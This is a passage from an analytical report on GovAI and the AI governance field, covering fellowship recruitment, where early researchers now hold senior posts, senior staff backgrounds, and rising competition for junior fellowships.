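There is little evidence that recruitment itself changed. GovAI judged applicants to the first Washington fellowship by the same four criteria as its London fellows, and the notice for 2027 repeats them with almost the same descriptions. GovAI now lists two right-leaning think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, among the places where its "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have worked. It may have recruited conservatives, or its fellows may have found jobs there afterwards. GovAI's annual report lists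 the Foundation for American Innovation as a destination for its 2025 graduates.

Political balance would not by itself produce a range of opinion about AI, because a Republican and a Democrat may both believe that advanced AI is close and dangerous. GovAI still expects fellows to want a career helping society through "the transition to a world with advanced AI", so people who doubt it is coming have little reason to apply, whatever their party. GovAI could resolve much of the uncertainty about its applicants' and fellows' views by publishing anonymous figures on the politics and AI expectations of the applicants it accepts and rejects.

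### Who holds the senior posts

As new kinds of people have joined the field, the founding cohort has moved into more senior roles. Nine of the 13 early researchers in the earlier table of degrees appear on GovAI's page for November 2026 as staff, affiliates or board members.

| Researcher | Post in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Senior director of frontier strategy and governance, Google DeepMind |
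| Ben Garfinkel | Executive director, GovAI |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Director of research, Institute for Law and AI |
| Toby Shevlane | Chief executive, Mantic, an AI forecasting company |
| Robert Trager | International governance lead, GovAI |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Baobao Zhang | Associate professor, Syracuse University |
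| Jeffrey Ding | Assistant professor, George Washington University, and GovAI board member |

People who have stayed in touch with GovAI are more likely to appear on the page, and the four it leaves out may have done better or worse. Even so, members of one small group now help run a leading AI company's governance work, a government institute, a legal institute and the centre where most of them once worked. Others from the same circle lead CSET, Horizon and the Beijing-linked organisation Concordia AI.

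Eleven people hold leadership or senior research posts at GovAI. At least four of them worked on AI governance before 2022: Garfinkel, Anderljung, Trager and Jonas Freund, who co-founded the Legal Priorities Project as Jonas Schuett. The chief of staff, Georg Arndt, was a project manager at FHI. Three of the four board members, Ding, Toner and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also come from the early institutes.

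Any growing field would show some of this continuity. A researcher who began in 2018 had eight years' experience by 2026, and almost nobody outside the cohort had studied the subject for so long. The better test is whether people with long careers elsewhere can also reach the top. GovAI has published biographies for ten of its 11 senior staff. The ten came mostly from universities, research organisations and charities, and none came from a long career in government. GovAI also plans to appoint a head of US policy. That choice will be important because the post carries authority over research in the place where GovAI's leaders have least experience.

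### The way in for junior candidates

In 2020, someone with an undergraduate degree and some research potential could apply to be a researcher at GovAI. The organisation's 2026 staff page lists no such position. Newcomers usually begin with a three-month fellowship and may then win a one-year post as a research scholar. Once they have "substantial research experience", they can compete for a two-year contract as a research fellow.

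There are many more entry-level places than there used to be, but applicants have multiplied faster. GovAI's fellowship received about 18,000 applications in 2025. GovAI gives the number of fellows as 81 in one part of its annual report and 74 in another. By the higher figure, places rose 16-fold between the first fellowship in 2019 and 2025, while applications rose about 72-fold, so an applicant's chance fell from roughly one in 50 to one in 222. Some of the extra applicants may apply to everything, in which case a well-qualified candidate's chances have fallen by less. The Institute for Law and AI received 9.5 times as many applications for its research fellowship in 2025 as in 2024, while its staff grew by 40 per cent.

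GovAI's figures also show the bottleneck Brundage described. In 2025 it ran three groups of fellows, averaging 27 people each, and its research team grew from 11 people to 17. Even with 17 people, the team was smaller than a typical group of fellows, so GovAI had to find supervisors elsewhere. Hiring more juniors would not have solved this, because they would have needed supervision too.

About 60 per cent of alumni of GovAI's fellowship have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. GovAI's favourite example of a successful progression is Lennart Heim, who arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience and became a research scholar, then a staff researcher. Within about two years of arriving, he was advising governments on the computing power behind advanced AI. He later left to lead a team at RAND.

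People with established careers may also have to start near the bottom. Bennett, now a research manager at GovAI, has a doctorate in philosophy and was a university lecturer for five years. He entered the field through a part-time research programme and then a GovAI winter fellowship.
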